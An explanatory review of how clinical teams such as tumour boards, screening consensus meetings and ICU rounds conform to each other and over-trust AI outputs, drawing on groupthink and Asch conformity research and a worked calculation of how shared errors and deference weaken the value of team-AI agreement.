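# Group conformity and collective over-trust when clinical teams and AI systems agree

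## How clinical teams decide with an AI, and what over-trust means

Clinicians make many of their most important decisions in groups. Cancer specialists agree on treatment in tumour boards, radiologists settle doubtful mammograms in consensus meetings, and intensive-care staff set the day's plan on a shared round. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now provide some of the information these groups use, such as a mark on an image, a risk score or a written recommendation. Collective over-trust means that a group believes such a system, or its own consensus with the system, is more reliable than it is. Psychologists have long studied how cohesive groups agree too early (groupthink) and how members change their judgements to match other people's (conformity). Researchers have begun to study how AI affects either more recently, and they have rarely observed real clinical teams making decisions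 with it.

In a hypothetical case, an elderly woman arrives in an emergency department, dizzy and with an irregular pulse. The junior doctor suspects atrial fibrillation, a rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke, and the senior doctor agrees. The software in the electrocardiogram machine prints the same diagnosis above the tracing. Nobody runs a longer recording, which would have shown harmless extra beats on a normal rhythm, and the woman goes home with a blood thinner she did not need. If the printout had differed from the doctors' diagnosis, one of them would probably have ordered the longer recording.

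Researchers have documented that software can contribute to clinical errors. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a wrong automated reading of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary rhythm drugs and blood thinners in 10%. This kind of electrocardiogram software predates modern machine learning. It is much harder to say whether a second doctor's agreement makes a missed test more or less likely.

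### The tools in use in 2026

Clinical teams now encounter roughly three forms of AI: software that reads images, scores that estimate a patient's risk, and language models that summarise or advise. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, more than 80% of 1,692 US physicians reported using AI at work, about double the share in 2023. Nearly 40% used it for summaries of research and standards of care, 26 percentage points more than in 2024. These figures are self-reported and cover paperwork as well as diagnosis.

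TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* describes a JAMA study of usage logs from OpenEvidence, a platform that answers clinical questions. The platform had 355 active clinicians in January 2024 and 703,265 in June 2026, and about half of physicians' use concerned clinical decisions. OpenEvidence supplied the data and employs three of the study's authors. Oncologists and haematologists, who sit on tumour boards, were the heaviest users. A board may therefore include members who have already asked a language model about the case privately, even if the board itself does not use AI.

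Risk scores work differently because clinicians receive them without asking. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* evaluated one on general wards for a year. The score raised alerts for 2,906 of 35,627 admissions, and staff reassessed or treated 48.4% of those patients within 24 hours. Reviewing the alerts was optional, so staff passed over them about as often as they acted on them.

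### A tumour board

At a tumour board, surgeons, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and others meet to recommend treatment for patients with cancer. *Team functioning across different tumour types* describes the usual procedure at a Swiss cancer centre. Staff register the patient beforehand in a shared database. The treating physician presents the case, the group reviews the imaging and pathology reports, and the centre records the decision and who was present. The treating physician then takes the recommendation to the patient, whose preferences are not considered until then.

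*Analysis of communication styles underpinning clinical decision-making in cancer multidisciplinary team meetings* found that in 30 video-recorded meetings of three British cancer teams, surgeons spoke 47% of the time, specialist nurses 4% and coordinators 1%. *Cancer multidisciplinary team meetings*, which likewise covers 822 patients in 30 meetings, reports that the average discussion lasted about a minute and a half, although the longest ran past fifteen minutes. If a surgeon repeats an AI's answer in such a meeting, it has a good chance of being recorded without much argument.

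The AI's output can come before the group's discussion (AI-first) or after it (team-first). Buhr, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations*, tested the team-first order on 17 real patients in Mainz. Two small language models running on a laptop produced recommendations before the meeting. The board discussed each patient as usual, without knowing which cases the models had processed, and saw the output only after deciding. The ethics committee required this order so that the models would not be the main influence on the decision. It allowed the board to correct a decision only if the output revealed something the board had overlooked or misjudged. This happened once, when a model's output included a scan finding that nobody had yet followed up.

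A team can easily become AI-first without meaning to, because language models can also write the case summary that a board hears at the start. In *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations*, clinicians rated such summaries between 3.57 and 4.59 out of 5, while treatment recommendations averaged only 2.0 to 3.6. A summary looks less like advice than a recommendation does, but it determines which facts the board will discuss. *The AI Colleague* (Yuh, Cho and Lee, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a draft imaging report anchors the board's discussion.

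### Double reading of mammograms

Breast screening has the most formal procedure of the three settings. In the German programme, two radiologists read each woman's images independently. If either finds something suspicious, both readers meet with at least one head radiologist in a consensus conference. If the suspicion remains after the discussion, the programme recalls the woman for further tests.

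Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied the AI software Vara MG inside this procedure at 12 sites. Before the reading, the software puts a "normal" tag on examinations it scores as highly unsuspicious. After the reading, if the radiologist has found nothing but the software has scored the images as highly suspicious, it shows an alert marking the region, and the radiologist has to accept or reject the alert. Each radiologist chose separately whether to use the AI viewer, and those who did not use it did not see the AI's results. For 152,970 of the 260,739 women in the AI group, only one of the two readers used it.

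Other programmes place the AI elsewhere:

- Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, kept the AI's result from both radiologists during their first reading and let them see it in the consensus meeting. The AI could also send a case to that meeting by itself.
- In the British GEMINI study, which *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports, neither the two readers nor the arbitrator saw the AI's opinion. Where they decided against recall and the AI had flagged the woman, two or three senior readers looked again, with the AI's regions in front of them.
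- *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* tested, on past images, a workflow in which the AI stands in as second reader whenever its result matches the first reader's. A second human looks only when the two differ.

The last of these makes the problem in the invented case part of the rules, because the check ends when one person and the AI agree. That may be reasonable if their errors are independent, but it is risky if they tend to miss the same cancers.

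### An intensive-care round

On an intensive-care round, the team goes from patient to patient and sets the plan for the day. *Clinician-Driven Design of VitalPAD* describes rounds that typically involve five to ten people. The nurse, the respiratory therapist and a senior trainee physician report on the patient's state and the night's events. The senior trainee sums up the open problems, the team discusses what to do, and a junior trainee or the staff physician writes down the orders before the group moves on. On other rounds, such as those in the four units of *Nursing workload associated with the frequency of multidisciplinary rounds*, the physician in charge opens with a diagnosis and a plan, so the other professions have already heard the preferred answer when they comment.

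The length of ICU rounds and who attends them vary a good deal. Hillmann, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2021), in *Structure and concept of ICU rounds*, surveyed 390 German units in 2017 and calculated that rounds took about 4.3 minutes per patient, compared with a median of 15 minutes in an earlier Canadian survey. Pharmacists regularly joined rounds in 85% of the Canadian units and almost never in the German ones. Rank also affects decisions. Küpper, Schmucker and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualising ventilation decisions*, spent 97 hours observing two German units and found ventilator settings that followed an absent consultant's known preference. Nurses and physicians there also reported that doctors responded more slowly when a less experienced nurse raised the alarm.

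An AI's output can reach a clinical team before its round begins. In the sepsis warning systems that Yuh and colleagues describe in American hospitals, a nurse evaluates the alert and contacts the physician, and together they decide whether to start treatment. If this happens before a round, the team sees a patient after two colleagues have already made that decision. AI output can also arrive at the end of a round. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (Verma, Bains and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot of software that listens to the round and drafts a single document from it.

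*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found 13 that agreed that the clinician remains responsible for the decision. Two others pointed out that vendors, developers and workflow designers had meanwhile gained influence over it. Knowing who signed off on a decision is therefore not enough to establish who or what shaped it.

### Four terms and how to count them

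Automation bias means favouring an automated system's output over contrary evidence or one's own correct judgement. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes Mosier and colleagues' formal definition, which reads in part, "the tendency to use automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". The bias produces omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and commission errors, in which they act on wrong advice. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment with simple drug alerts, found both. Participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to warn them than when they had no software. The problem has persisted with newer systems. Of the 57 studies in Strong and colleagues' review that measured trust, ten described over-reliance or related trouble.

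*Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* describes automation bias as also leading people to favour the system over their peers' advice. A colleague who doubts the AI's output then has to persuade teammates who may be more inclined to believe the AI.

Over-trust is believing that an AI system, or a consensus that includes it, is more reliable than it really is. Over-reliance is the behaviour of following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is the behaviour of rejecting it when it is right. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports an example of under-reliance: 227 radiologists gave an AI's output too little weight and on average became no more accurate with its help, although the AI outperformed most of them. A team may over-trust an AI without over-relying on it, if the AI happens to be right all month, and a hurried team may follow an AI that it does not much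 believe in. Strong and colleagues could not say how far belief and behaviour diverge, since 41 of the 57 studies measured trust by asking people about it and only 17 observed what people did.

Counting over-reliance and under-reliance requires a table with four cells. The figures here are invented for 100 cases, 90 of which the AI gets right.

| | Team gives the AI's answer | Team gives another answer |
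|---|---|---|
| AI right (90 cases) | 84: appropriate reliance | 6: under-reliance |
| AI wrong (10 cases) | 5: over-reliance | 5: appropriate rejection |

The over-reliance rate is 5 out of 10, or 50%, because it counts only the cases in which the AI was wrong. The under-reliance rate is 6 out of 90, or about 7%. The team and the AI agree in 89 of 100 cases, which looks good, but neither this figure nor accuracy reveals the 50% over-reliance rate. A team that copied the AI every time would be right in 90 cases, while the team in the table can be right in 89 at most, and only if it finds the correct answer each time it rejects a wrong one.

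The table also assumes that the correct answer is known, but clinical records often do not contain it. In the Mainz tumour board, one model matched the board in 16 of 17 cases on whether to aim for cure or palliation, but that agreement does not show whether either was right. Screening can confirm cancers by biopsy, but only in women who are recalled. Such data are worst at revealing errors that clinicians and the AI share. Lehnen and colleagues, for example, counted an examination as negative when nobody recommended further work-up, so a cancer that both readers and the AI missed would count as a correct negative.

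### Three routes to the same answer

A second difficulty lies in the word "follow". A final decision that matches the AI's output may have come about in quite different ways.

If the team reached its answer independently, as the Mainz board did before it saw the models' output, agreement with the AI is evidence that the answer is correct. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the team and the AI make the same mistakes.

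The team may instead have had no firm view, or a different one, and adopted the AI's output. This can be sensible when the AI is more accurate than the team. But agreement reached this way is no further evidence that the output is correct, and anyone who treats it as confirmation counts the same opinion twice.

When a team agrees with an AI, some members may have deferred to colleagues who had themselves deferred to the AI. Suppose one radiologist changes her reading after an alert and argues for recall in the consensus conference, and the other reader, who never opened the AI viewer, goes along with her. The record shows that two readers and a head radiologist agreed, but their agreement may rest entirely on one alert. This could have happened in the German screening study whenever only one reader used the AI, although the published counts do not show how often it did. The second reader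 may not even know where an opinion came from. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists reviewed a first reader's marks, and for half of the cases they did not know whether a human or the AI had made them.

Minutes and signatures look the same in all three situations. Telling them apart requires a record of what each member thought before anyone saw the AI's output, and of who saw that output and when. An experiment can also deliberately give some teams a wrong answer.

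### What the evidence has to answer

To test directly whether agreement with an AI makes clinical teams check less, researchers could count how often teams order another examination or reopen an image when the AI's output matches their view, and compare that with how often teams without an AI do so. Final decisions alone cannot show whether agreement reduced checking.

Groups may over-rely on an AI more or less than individuals do. A group has more chances to notice that the AI is wrong, but it also has senior members whom others follow. A fair test compares a group's over-reliance rate with that of its members deciding alone, using the same AI and the same cases.

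A team working with an AI amplifies bias if the two together show a larger systematic error, for instance against patients of one age or ethnic group, than either shows alone. To test for this, a study has to measure the team alone, the AI alone and the two together.

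## What research on groupthink and conformity has established

Researchers have repeated the main conformity experiment dozens of times with similar results, but most of the theory behind groupthink has done poorly in tests.

### Janis's model

The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the concept of groupthink in the early 1970s to explain why capable advisers had backed disastrous policies. He compared decisions he regarded as fiascoes, including the Bay of Pigs invasion and the escalation of the Vietnam War, with two that went well, the Marshall Plan and the handling of the Cuban missile crisis. He defined groupthink as the way people think when they belong to a close group and their wish for unanimity outweighs their motivation to appraise the alternatives realistically (quoted in Aldag and Fuller, 1993, *Beyond Fiasco*).

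Janis and his colleague Leon Mann traced groupthink to stress. Someone who faces a painful choice may stop looking for bad news and explain away warnings, and they saw groupthink as the same avoidance in a group. In the model, certain conditions first make a group seek agreement too early. This then shows in eight symptoms, which lead to seven faults in the decision.

| Stage | What Janis listed |
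|---|---|
| Conditions | Cohesion; insulation from outsiders; no tradition of impartial leadership; no norm of methodical procedure; members with similar backgrounds and views; high stress with little hope of a better solution than the leader's; low self-esteem after failures, a difficult task or a moral dilemma |
| Symptoms | Illusion of invulnerability; belief in the group's own morality; shared rationalisation of warnings; stereotypes of outsiders; self-censorship; illusion of unanimity; pressure on dissenters; "mindguards" who keep unwelcome information from the group |
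| Decision faults | Incomplete survey of alternatives; incomplete survey of objectives; no second look at the preferred choice; no second look at rejected options; poor search for information; biased use of the information found; no contingency plan |

A hypothetical tumour board illustrates how the parts of groupthink combine. The members have worked together for years, and the surgeon who chairs the board opens by naming the operation she prefers. The radiologist has doubts about a lymph node but keeps them to himself (self-censorship). The chair takes his silence for agreement (illusion of unanimity). The coordinator has a letter from an outside pathologist who reads the biopsy differently, but decides not to bother the board with it (mindguarding). The board never discusses radiotherapy and makes no plan for what to do if the node turns out to be malignant.

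Janis considered cohesion necessary but not sufficient for groupthink. He also thought an investigator should use the term only after showing practically all of the symptoms, together with the conditions for groupthink and the resulting faults. By that standard the tumour board above would probably not qualify, since nobody in it feels invulnerable or stereotypes an opponent.

### How the model did in tests

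Historical cases partly support Janis's groupthink model. In 1992 Tetlock and colleagues coded ten decisions, Janis's seven and three others, and agreed with him about which of his seven were groupthink. Esser (1998) reports in *Alive and Well after 25 Years* that premature agreement was strongly linked to faults in a group's structure and procedures, but only weakly to cohesion and outside pressure. McCauley reanalysed the original cases in 1989 and found that every group had been cohesive and under threat, including the ones that decided well, so neither condition could separate good decisions from bad.

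Studies of known failures are also open to hindsight bias. Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that people who know a decision ended badly tend to infer that the process was bad too. Esser and Lindoerfer, for example, found twice as many statements that fitted groupthink as statements that contradicted it in the official report on the Challenger space shuttle accident, but admitted they had nothing to compare this with. Signs of agreement also became more common in the last day before the launch, but any group converges as its decision approaches. A hospital that reviews a missed diagnosis faces the same difficulty. It will find moments when somebody could have objected, but it might find just as many in meetings where the team got the diagnosis right.

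Esser reviewed eleven laboratory experiments, which avoid this problem because the researcher sets the conditions beforehand. Researchers varied cohesion by, for instance, forming groups of friends or of strangers, or telling members that their personalities matched, but this made little difference. In Leana's 1985 experiment, the less cohesive groups censored themselves more, the opposite of what Janis predicted. Mullen and colleagues pooled nine studies in 1994 and found no overall relation between cohesion and the quality of decisions, although their data did not rule out that large groups held together by personal liking decide worse. Turner and colleagues objected that most of these experiments never got the members to see themselves as a group. If so, cohesion has not been tested fairly, and a surgical team that has worked together for ten years could still behave as Janis described.

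The results on directive leadership were much more consistent. In 1977, Flowers trained some leaders to press for their own solution and others to invite discussion. Groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts. In Leana's experiment, groups whose leader announced a preference early discussed fewer options and tended to adopt the leader's, although members privately agreed with their group's choice less than members of other groups did. Richardson found in 1994 that groups with directive leaders reported more self-censorship and mentioned fewer facts.

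Aldag and Fuller accept that leadership is the best-supported part of the model, but argue that this finding is partly true by definition. If a leader cuts off discussion of alternatives, the group's survey of alternatives will be incomplete. This is a fair criticism of the studies that counted solutions, but it applies less to the counts of facts, because a leader can argue for one option without stopping anyone from reporting what they know.

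Kameda and Sugimori found that groups required to be unanimous made worse decisions than groups that could decide by majority. Kroon and colleagues told some groups that they would have to account for their decision, either together or as individuals. Those groups had more difficulty agreeing and made better and less risky decisions, especially when each member was individually accountable. Clinical meetings often do the opposite, with the whole group seeking a consensus and one physician signing for it.

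None of this evidence tests Janis's whole model, and Aldag and Fuller knew of no study that had tried to, or whose results all matched his predictions. The experiments used students working on hypothetical or simulated problems, not managers or politicians making real decisions. Aldag and Fuller also objected to treating agreement as pathological. Most groups that solve problems believe they are right and put some pressure on members to agree, and converging on the majority view is good when the majority is correct.

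Esser was more sympathetic, but he too thought it was too early to say whether the theory should stand. He thought its main value so far was the ideas it had prompted. Researchers could not measure the symptoms reliably. One commercial questionnaire had a scale for each of the eight symptoms, with reliabilities from 0.02 to 0.46, where 1 would mean that a scale's items measure the same thing perfectly. More than a decade later, Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, counted 24 variables in the model, of which researchers had adequately tested only a few. Aldag recalled in *The Psychologist* that he and Fuller had already found at least four views of what "groupthink" means.

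### Groupthink in clinical teams

There is even less research on clinical teams. DiPierro, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Groupthink among health professional teams in patient care*, searched eight databases and found 22 articles about groupthink among health professionals caring for patients. Only four reported empirical research, and most of the others were commentaries or narrative reviews. Definitions of groupthink in clinical practice also varied across the articles. The reviewers called for ways to measure groupthink and for studies that validate the concept in clinical settings, which suggests the field is far from estimating how often it happens.

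In a typical commentary, *Cognitive biases in pediatric cardiac care*, Padovani, Roy and colleagues (2024) recommend multidisciplinary discussion as a protection against hasty individual judgement. They warn, however, that members may suppress dissent for the sake of unanimity, and that juniors may hesitate to challenge seniors, which they call the authority gradient effect. They add that people remember the beginning and end of a case presentation best, so the order in which a child's operations come up can change how members see the case. These claims are plausible and agree with what observers have seen on hospital wards, but they are based on experience and the general literature. The authors have no data on how often any of these effects changes a decision in a meeting.

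For a clinical team, the laboratory results on leadership and decision rules are more useful than the full groupthink model. On some intensive-care rounds, the physician in charge opens with a diagnosis and a plan, which is close to what the directive leaders in the experiments did. Whether the team is cohesive or feels invulnerable seems to matter less.

### Asch's experiment

In *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, Solomon Asch (1956) tested what a person will say when everyone else in the room gives an answer that he can see is wrong. Groups of seven to nine male college students sat in a classroom and looked at two cards. One card showed a single line, and the other showed three lines, one of them equal in length to the first. The students called out which line matched, in seating order. All but one of them were working with Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they gave the same wrong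 answer. The real subject sat second from the end, so he heard all but one of the others' answers before giving his own.

The task was easy enough that 37 students who wrote down their answers alone made errors less than 1% of the time. The 123 students who faced a unanimous majority gave wrong answers in 36.8% of the critical rounds. Of these 123, 24% never gave in, while 27% gave in at least eight times out of twelve.

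About two-thirds of the answers were therefore correct, and critics complain that textbooks leave this out. *Manufacturing Pessimism* calls the usual account selective emphasis, and *Rethinking conformity and imitation* argues that the number of lone students who told the truth is the more impressive result. The criticism is reasonable, but it would be a serious loss if members of a clinical team gave wrong answers in a third of the cases they get right when alone.

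In a 1955 article for general readers, Asch reported how the size of the majority affected conformity. One opponent had almost no effect. Subjects answered wrongly 13.6% of the time against two opponents and 31.8% against three, and adding more people made little further difference.

Breaking the majority's unanimity had a much larger effect. When one other person in the room answered correctly, subjects gave wrong answers only a quarter as often. The disagreement evidently mattered more than whether the dissenter was right. When Asch had some dissenters choose a line that was further from the truth than the majority's choice, subjects' errors still dropped to 9%.

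If the partner joined the majority halfway through, the subject began to conform about as often as subjects who had never had a partner. Errors rose less if the partner left the room, claiming an appointment with the dean. In a meeting, a colleague who raises a doubt and then withdraws it may therefore leave the remaining doubters more likely to conform than a colleague who raises a doubt and is then called away.

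Afterwards, every subject who had conformed underestimated how often he had done so. Research on trust in AI relies heavily on asking clinicians what influenced them, so it may underestimate conformity in the same way.

### Does the result still hold?

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment in Bern, where 210 people took part in groups with five confederates. On the standard task they found an error rate of 33%, close to Asch's. They cite a meta-analysis by Bond and Smith that found an average rate of 25% across 44 strict replications, most of them with male American students. Later studies found rates of 25% in Japan and 35% in Bosnia and Herzegovina.

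Subjects may go along with a group's wrong answer about the length of a line because they lose nothing by doing so. Franzen and Mader tested this by paying some participants for correct answers. The error rate fell to 25%, so money weakened the effect but did not remove it. They also found 38% conformity on political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power. Of the personality traits they measured, only openness was convincingly related to how people responded to the group.

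Paying people for accuracy may increase conformity when the task is hard. Baron and colleagues, whose experiment Franzen and Mader describe, asked 90 people to identify suspects after two confederates had given wrong answers. A reward for accuracy cut conformity by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was difficult. The sample was small, and other studies of incentives contradict one another. But the result makes sense, because people who badly want to be right and cannot tell for themselves will look to others. Telling a radiologist how much depends on her reading of a doubtful mammogram may therefore make her more likely to adopt her colleagues' view.

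### Two reasons to conform

In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard separated two motives that Asch's experiment had mixed together. Normative influence is conforming to be accepted or to avoid the consequences of standing out, while informational influence is conforming because other people's answers are evidence of what is true. To tell the two apart, they had some subjects answer face to face and others anonymously, by pressing a button behind a partition. Conformity fell when answers were anonymous but did not disappear, which suggests that people were not conforming only to avoid embarrassment. It rose when the experimenters offered the most accurate groups a prize, which gave members a reason not to let the others down. It was also higher when subjects had to judge the lines from memory and were less sure of what they had seen.

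Asch's interviews contain examples of both motives. Some subjects who conformed most had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the others were right. Others took the disagreement as a sign of a defect in themselves, which they tried to hide by blending in. Several suspected that the majority was following the first speaker or had fallen for an optical illusion, but went along anyway.

According to Esser, McCauley drew a related distinction between members of Janis's groups who privately accepted the group's view (internalisation) and those who only agreed in public (compliance). McCauley found compliance in two of the six groupthink decisions, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, and internalisation in the other four.

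The difference between complying and being persuaded matters in practice to anyone trying to improve clinical meetings. A nurse who complies still has her doubt, and a private question or an anonymous vote could bring it out. If the group has persuaded her, she no longer has a doubt that a vote after the discussion could reveal. Her change of mind may also have been sensible. For example, a junior doctor who adopts a cardiologist's reading of a tracing is usually more likely to be right than before.

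Tanya Beran, Alyshah Kaba and colleagues at the University of Calgary applied Asch's method in simulated wards. They had medical and nursing students report a patient's vital signs after hearing wrong values from peers who were in on the experiment. These students were more likely to report wrong values than students who had not heard the others, which shows that the effect extends to clinical findings, at least among students in a simulation. A pulse or a blood pressure is harder to read than the length of a line, so a trainee has good reason to doubt her own measurement when three others agree on a different one. The result therefore cannot show how much of the conformity came from deference and how much from honest uncertainty.

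### What groups leave out of the discussion

A group can also go wrong without anyone giving in. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the facts, 83% of the groups chose the candidate whom the full set of facts favoured. In other groups, each member received only some of this candidate's good points but all of his faults. These groups still had all the facts between them, but fewer than a quarter chose him. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because members can see the best choice only by pooling what each of them knows.

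Part of the explanation is simple probability. Suppose each member who knows a fact has the same chance *p* of mentioning it, independently of the others. If *n* members know the fact, the chance that it comes up at all is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

On a six-person tumour board with *p* = 0.3, a fact that everyone knows has an 88% chance of coming up, and a fact that only the specialist nurse knows has a 30% chance. Many tumour board discussions last only a minute or two, and *p* is smaller in a shorter discussion. With *p* = 0.1 the chances are 47% and 10%, so the shared fact is almost five times as likely to come up, compared with about three times when *p* = 0.3. The formula also assumes that everyone speaks equally readily, but in the British meetings described earlier surgeons did nearly half the talking and nurses very little, so the nurse's real chance would be lower.

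Members in hidden-profile studies often form a preference from the facts they already have and then argue for it, so they may not give a new fact much weight even when they hear it. A fact that several people repeat and can confirm also seems more solid than one that depends on a single person's word.

In the 1990s, James Larson, Caryn Christensen and colleagues studied how clinical teams share information. Each team consisted of a resident, an intern and a medical student. Before meeting, each member watched a different version of a videotaped interview with the same patient. Some facts appeared in all three versions and others in only one. The teams discussed more of the shared facts than of the unshared ones and brought the shared facts up earlier. When the researchers divided the facts so that the correct diagnosis depended on unshared ones, teams made more diagnostic errors. As the discussion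 went on, the residents, who were the senior members, increasingly repeated facts that only one person had contributed, which kept those facts under discussion.

A leader can increase or reduce how much information a group shares. Esser points out that three of the groupthink experiments gave each member facts that nobody else had, so the researchers could count how much members withheld without asking them. In two of those experiments, by Flowers and by Fodor and Smith, groups shared fewer facts when the leader pressed for a solution or had a strong need for power. On a ward round, a consultant who begins with the diagnosis may never learn what the night nurse saw. Even a nurse who is not afraid to contradict anyone may not think her observation is relevant once the plan seems settled.

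### Which of these mechanisms apply to an AI

Normative influence from an AI system itself should be weak, because the system will not take offence if a clinician contradicts it and cannot pass her over for promotion. Informational influence does not depend on the source having feelings. If a clinician believes that a system outperforms most radiologists, she has reason to treat its output as evidence and shift her judgement towards it, especially on a difficult image. The experiments on incentives suggest that she may shift further when she cares more about getting the answer right.

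The AI's output also has an advantage in the discussion. If a risk score appears on the screen in front of six people, all six know it, and by the formula above it is much more likely to come up than anything the nurse alone has noticed. The score is not more likely to be correct because everyone has seen it. A written case summary can give the nurse's observation the same advantage if the software finds her note in the record and includes it, because the whole board then knows what she noticed.

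Normative pressure can return when a colleague endorses the AI's recommendation. Suppose the senior surgeon reads the recommendation aloud and says she agrees. Anyone who then objects to it is also disagreeing with her. A registrar who would readily have overruled a computer now has to decide whether to contradict his boss in front of the team. By endorsing the recommendation early, the surgeon has also acted as a directive leader.

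It is less clear whether people would count the AI as another member of the majority. In Asch's experiment, subjects made more than twice as many errors against three opponents as against two. If a junior doctor treats an AI as a third voice beside two colleagues, its agreement with them could add considerably to the pressure to conform. If she sees it as an instrument, like a thermometer, its agreement might add only evidence. An AI that disagreed with her colleagues might also make it easier for her to speak up, as a dissenting partner did for Asch's subjects, even if the AI's own answer was wrong. These are extrapolations from experiments with people and need testing with AI systems.

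In one early test of conformity to machines, in 2018, Nicholas Hertz and Eva Wiese assigned participants to a group of computers, robots or humans and gave them an analytical task and a social one. People conformed to all three groups. They conformed to each about equally on the analytical task, but on the social task they conformed more when the group was more human. This fits an informational explanation, since people followed the machines most readily on the kind of problem they expected machines to be good at. Most people probably see reading medical images as an analytical task, but not discussing what a frail patient would want.

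Also in 2018, Nicole Salomons and colleagues had 30 people play a game with three robots in which no answer was objectively correct. Participants gave a preliminary answer and then a final one. Those who saw the robots' answers in between changed theirs to match 29% of the time, compared with 6% among those who did not. At first, the group that saw the answers conformed about as often as Asch's subjects had, but many stopped after the robots made a choice that turned out to be wrong. Conformity may therefore lessen where errors come to light quickly, but a cancer care team may wait years to learn that it was wrong, and often never does.

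In the same year, Anna-Lisa Vollmer and colleagues ran a version of Asch's line task with three small humanoid robots and did not find the effect in adults. Children aged seven to nine, however, often followed the robots' wrong answers. The adult results probably differ from those of the other two experiments because the task was different. An adult who can see which line is longer doesn't need a robot's opinion and loses nothing if the robot disapproves. Together, the three results suggest that adults follow machines mainly when they are unsure, which would make conformity to an AI more likely in hard clinical cases than in easy ones.

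All three experiments placed one person among several simple scripted machines, which could not argue for their answers as a language model can. Researchers have since begun to study panels of AI advisers. A tumour board, by contrast, has several people and usually one AI, so most of the social pressure to accept the AI's answer would come from colleagues who have already accepted it.

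## How much agreement between a team and an AI should count

Agreement is evidence that an answer is right, because two judges who are each usually right will agree on the right answer more often than on a wrong one. A simple calculation shows how much weaker this evidence is when a team and an AI make the same mistakes.

### Two judges who are each right 80% of the time

Suppose a patient has one of two equally likely diagnoses. A clinical team picks the right one 80% of the time, and so does an AI. Suppose also that their errors are independent, meaning the AI is no more likely to be wrong when the team is wrong. Both are then right in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both wrong in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. With only two possible diagnoses, they agree whenever both are wrong as well as whenever both are right, so they agree in 68% of cases. The agreed answer is right in 0.64/0.68, or 94%, of those cases.

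Errors may also be correlated. The correlation *r* is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when the team and the AI are wrong on exactly the same cases. It adds 0.16*r* (0.16 is 0.8 × 0.2) to the share of cases in which both are right, and the same amount to the share in which both are wrong. The agreed answer is then right in this proportion of cases:

(0.64 + 0.16*r*) / (0.68 + 0.32*r*)

| Out of 100 cases | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 1 |
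|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 72 | 80 |
| Only the team right | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Only the AI right | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 12 | 20 |
| Share of agreed answers that are right | 94% | 86% | 80% |

As the correlation *r* rises, the team and the AI agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right. One opinion that is right 80% of the time gives odds of 4 to 1 in favour of its answer. Two such opinions that agree give odds of 16 to 1 if they are independent, but only 6 to 1 if *r* = 0.5. At *r* = 1 the odds stay at 4 to 1 because the second opinion adds no information.

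The example assumes that the two diagnoses are equally likely, which is far from true in screening. If one person in a hundred has the disease, and the team and the AI each classify sick and healthy people correctly 80% of the time, a diagnosis of disease that both agree on is right only 14% of the time, even if their errors are independent.

Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more than two possible diagnoses, because independent judges who are both wrong will often choose different wrong answers. With four equally tempting wrong diagnoses, the agreed answer in the example would be right 98% of the time. In practice, some wrong diagnoses are more tempting than others. If a clot in the lung looks like pneumonia to nearly everyone, the number of other possible diagnoses makes little difference.

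### Deference has the same effect as shared error

Suppose the errors are initially independent, but the team sees the AI's answer before giving its final one, and switches to the AI's answer in a share *d* of their disagreements. They disagree in 32 of 100 cases, and the AI is right in 16 of those. Switching therefore moves 16*d* cases from "only the AI right" to "both right", and another 16*d* from "only the team right" to "both wrong". A correlation of *r* changed the table in the same way, so the same formula holds with *d* in place of *r*.

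In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) derive a more general version. In their model, a follower copies a leader's decision with a certain probability and otherwise decides independently. When leader and follower are equally accurate, Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance, equals the probability of copying.

A team that gives way to the AI in half of their disagreements can therefore be only 86% sure of an agreed answer. The team's own accuracy stays at 80%, because it loses as many right answers as it gains. A team that always defers to the AI always agrees with it, so an agreed answer is exactly as reliable as the AI's own, and the agreement gives the team no reason to be more confident.

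The formula assumes that the team cannot tell when the AI is right, but people can to some extent. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets, four of them medical, in which individuals received an AI's advice. When the advice contradicted their own answer, they adopted it 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. In the worked example, a team that switched at those rates would be right in 82% of all cases and in 91% of the cases where it agreed with the AI. Some ability to recognise bad advice helps, but the agreed answer is still less reliable than if the team had decided alone.

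### When the AI is more accurate than the team

If the AI is right 90% of the time and the team 80%, and their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 97% of the time. A team that always defers to the AI raises its own accuracy from 80% to 90%, which benefits patients. But the answers they agree on are then right only 90% of the time, and both are wrong in 10 cases out of 100 instead of 2. In eight of those ten, the team would have been right if it had not deferred.

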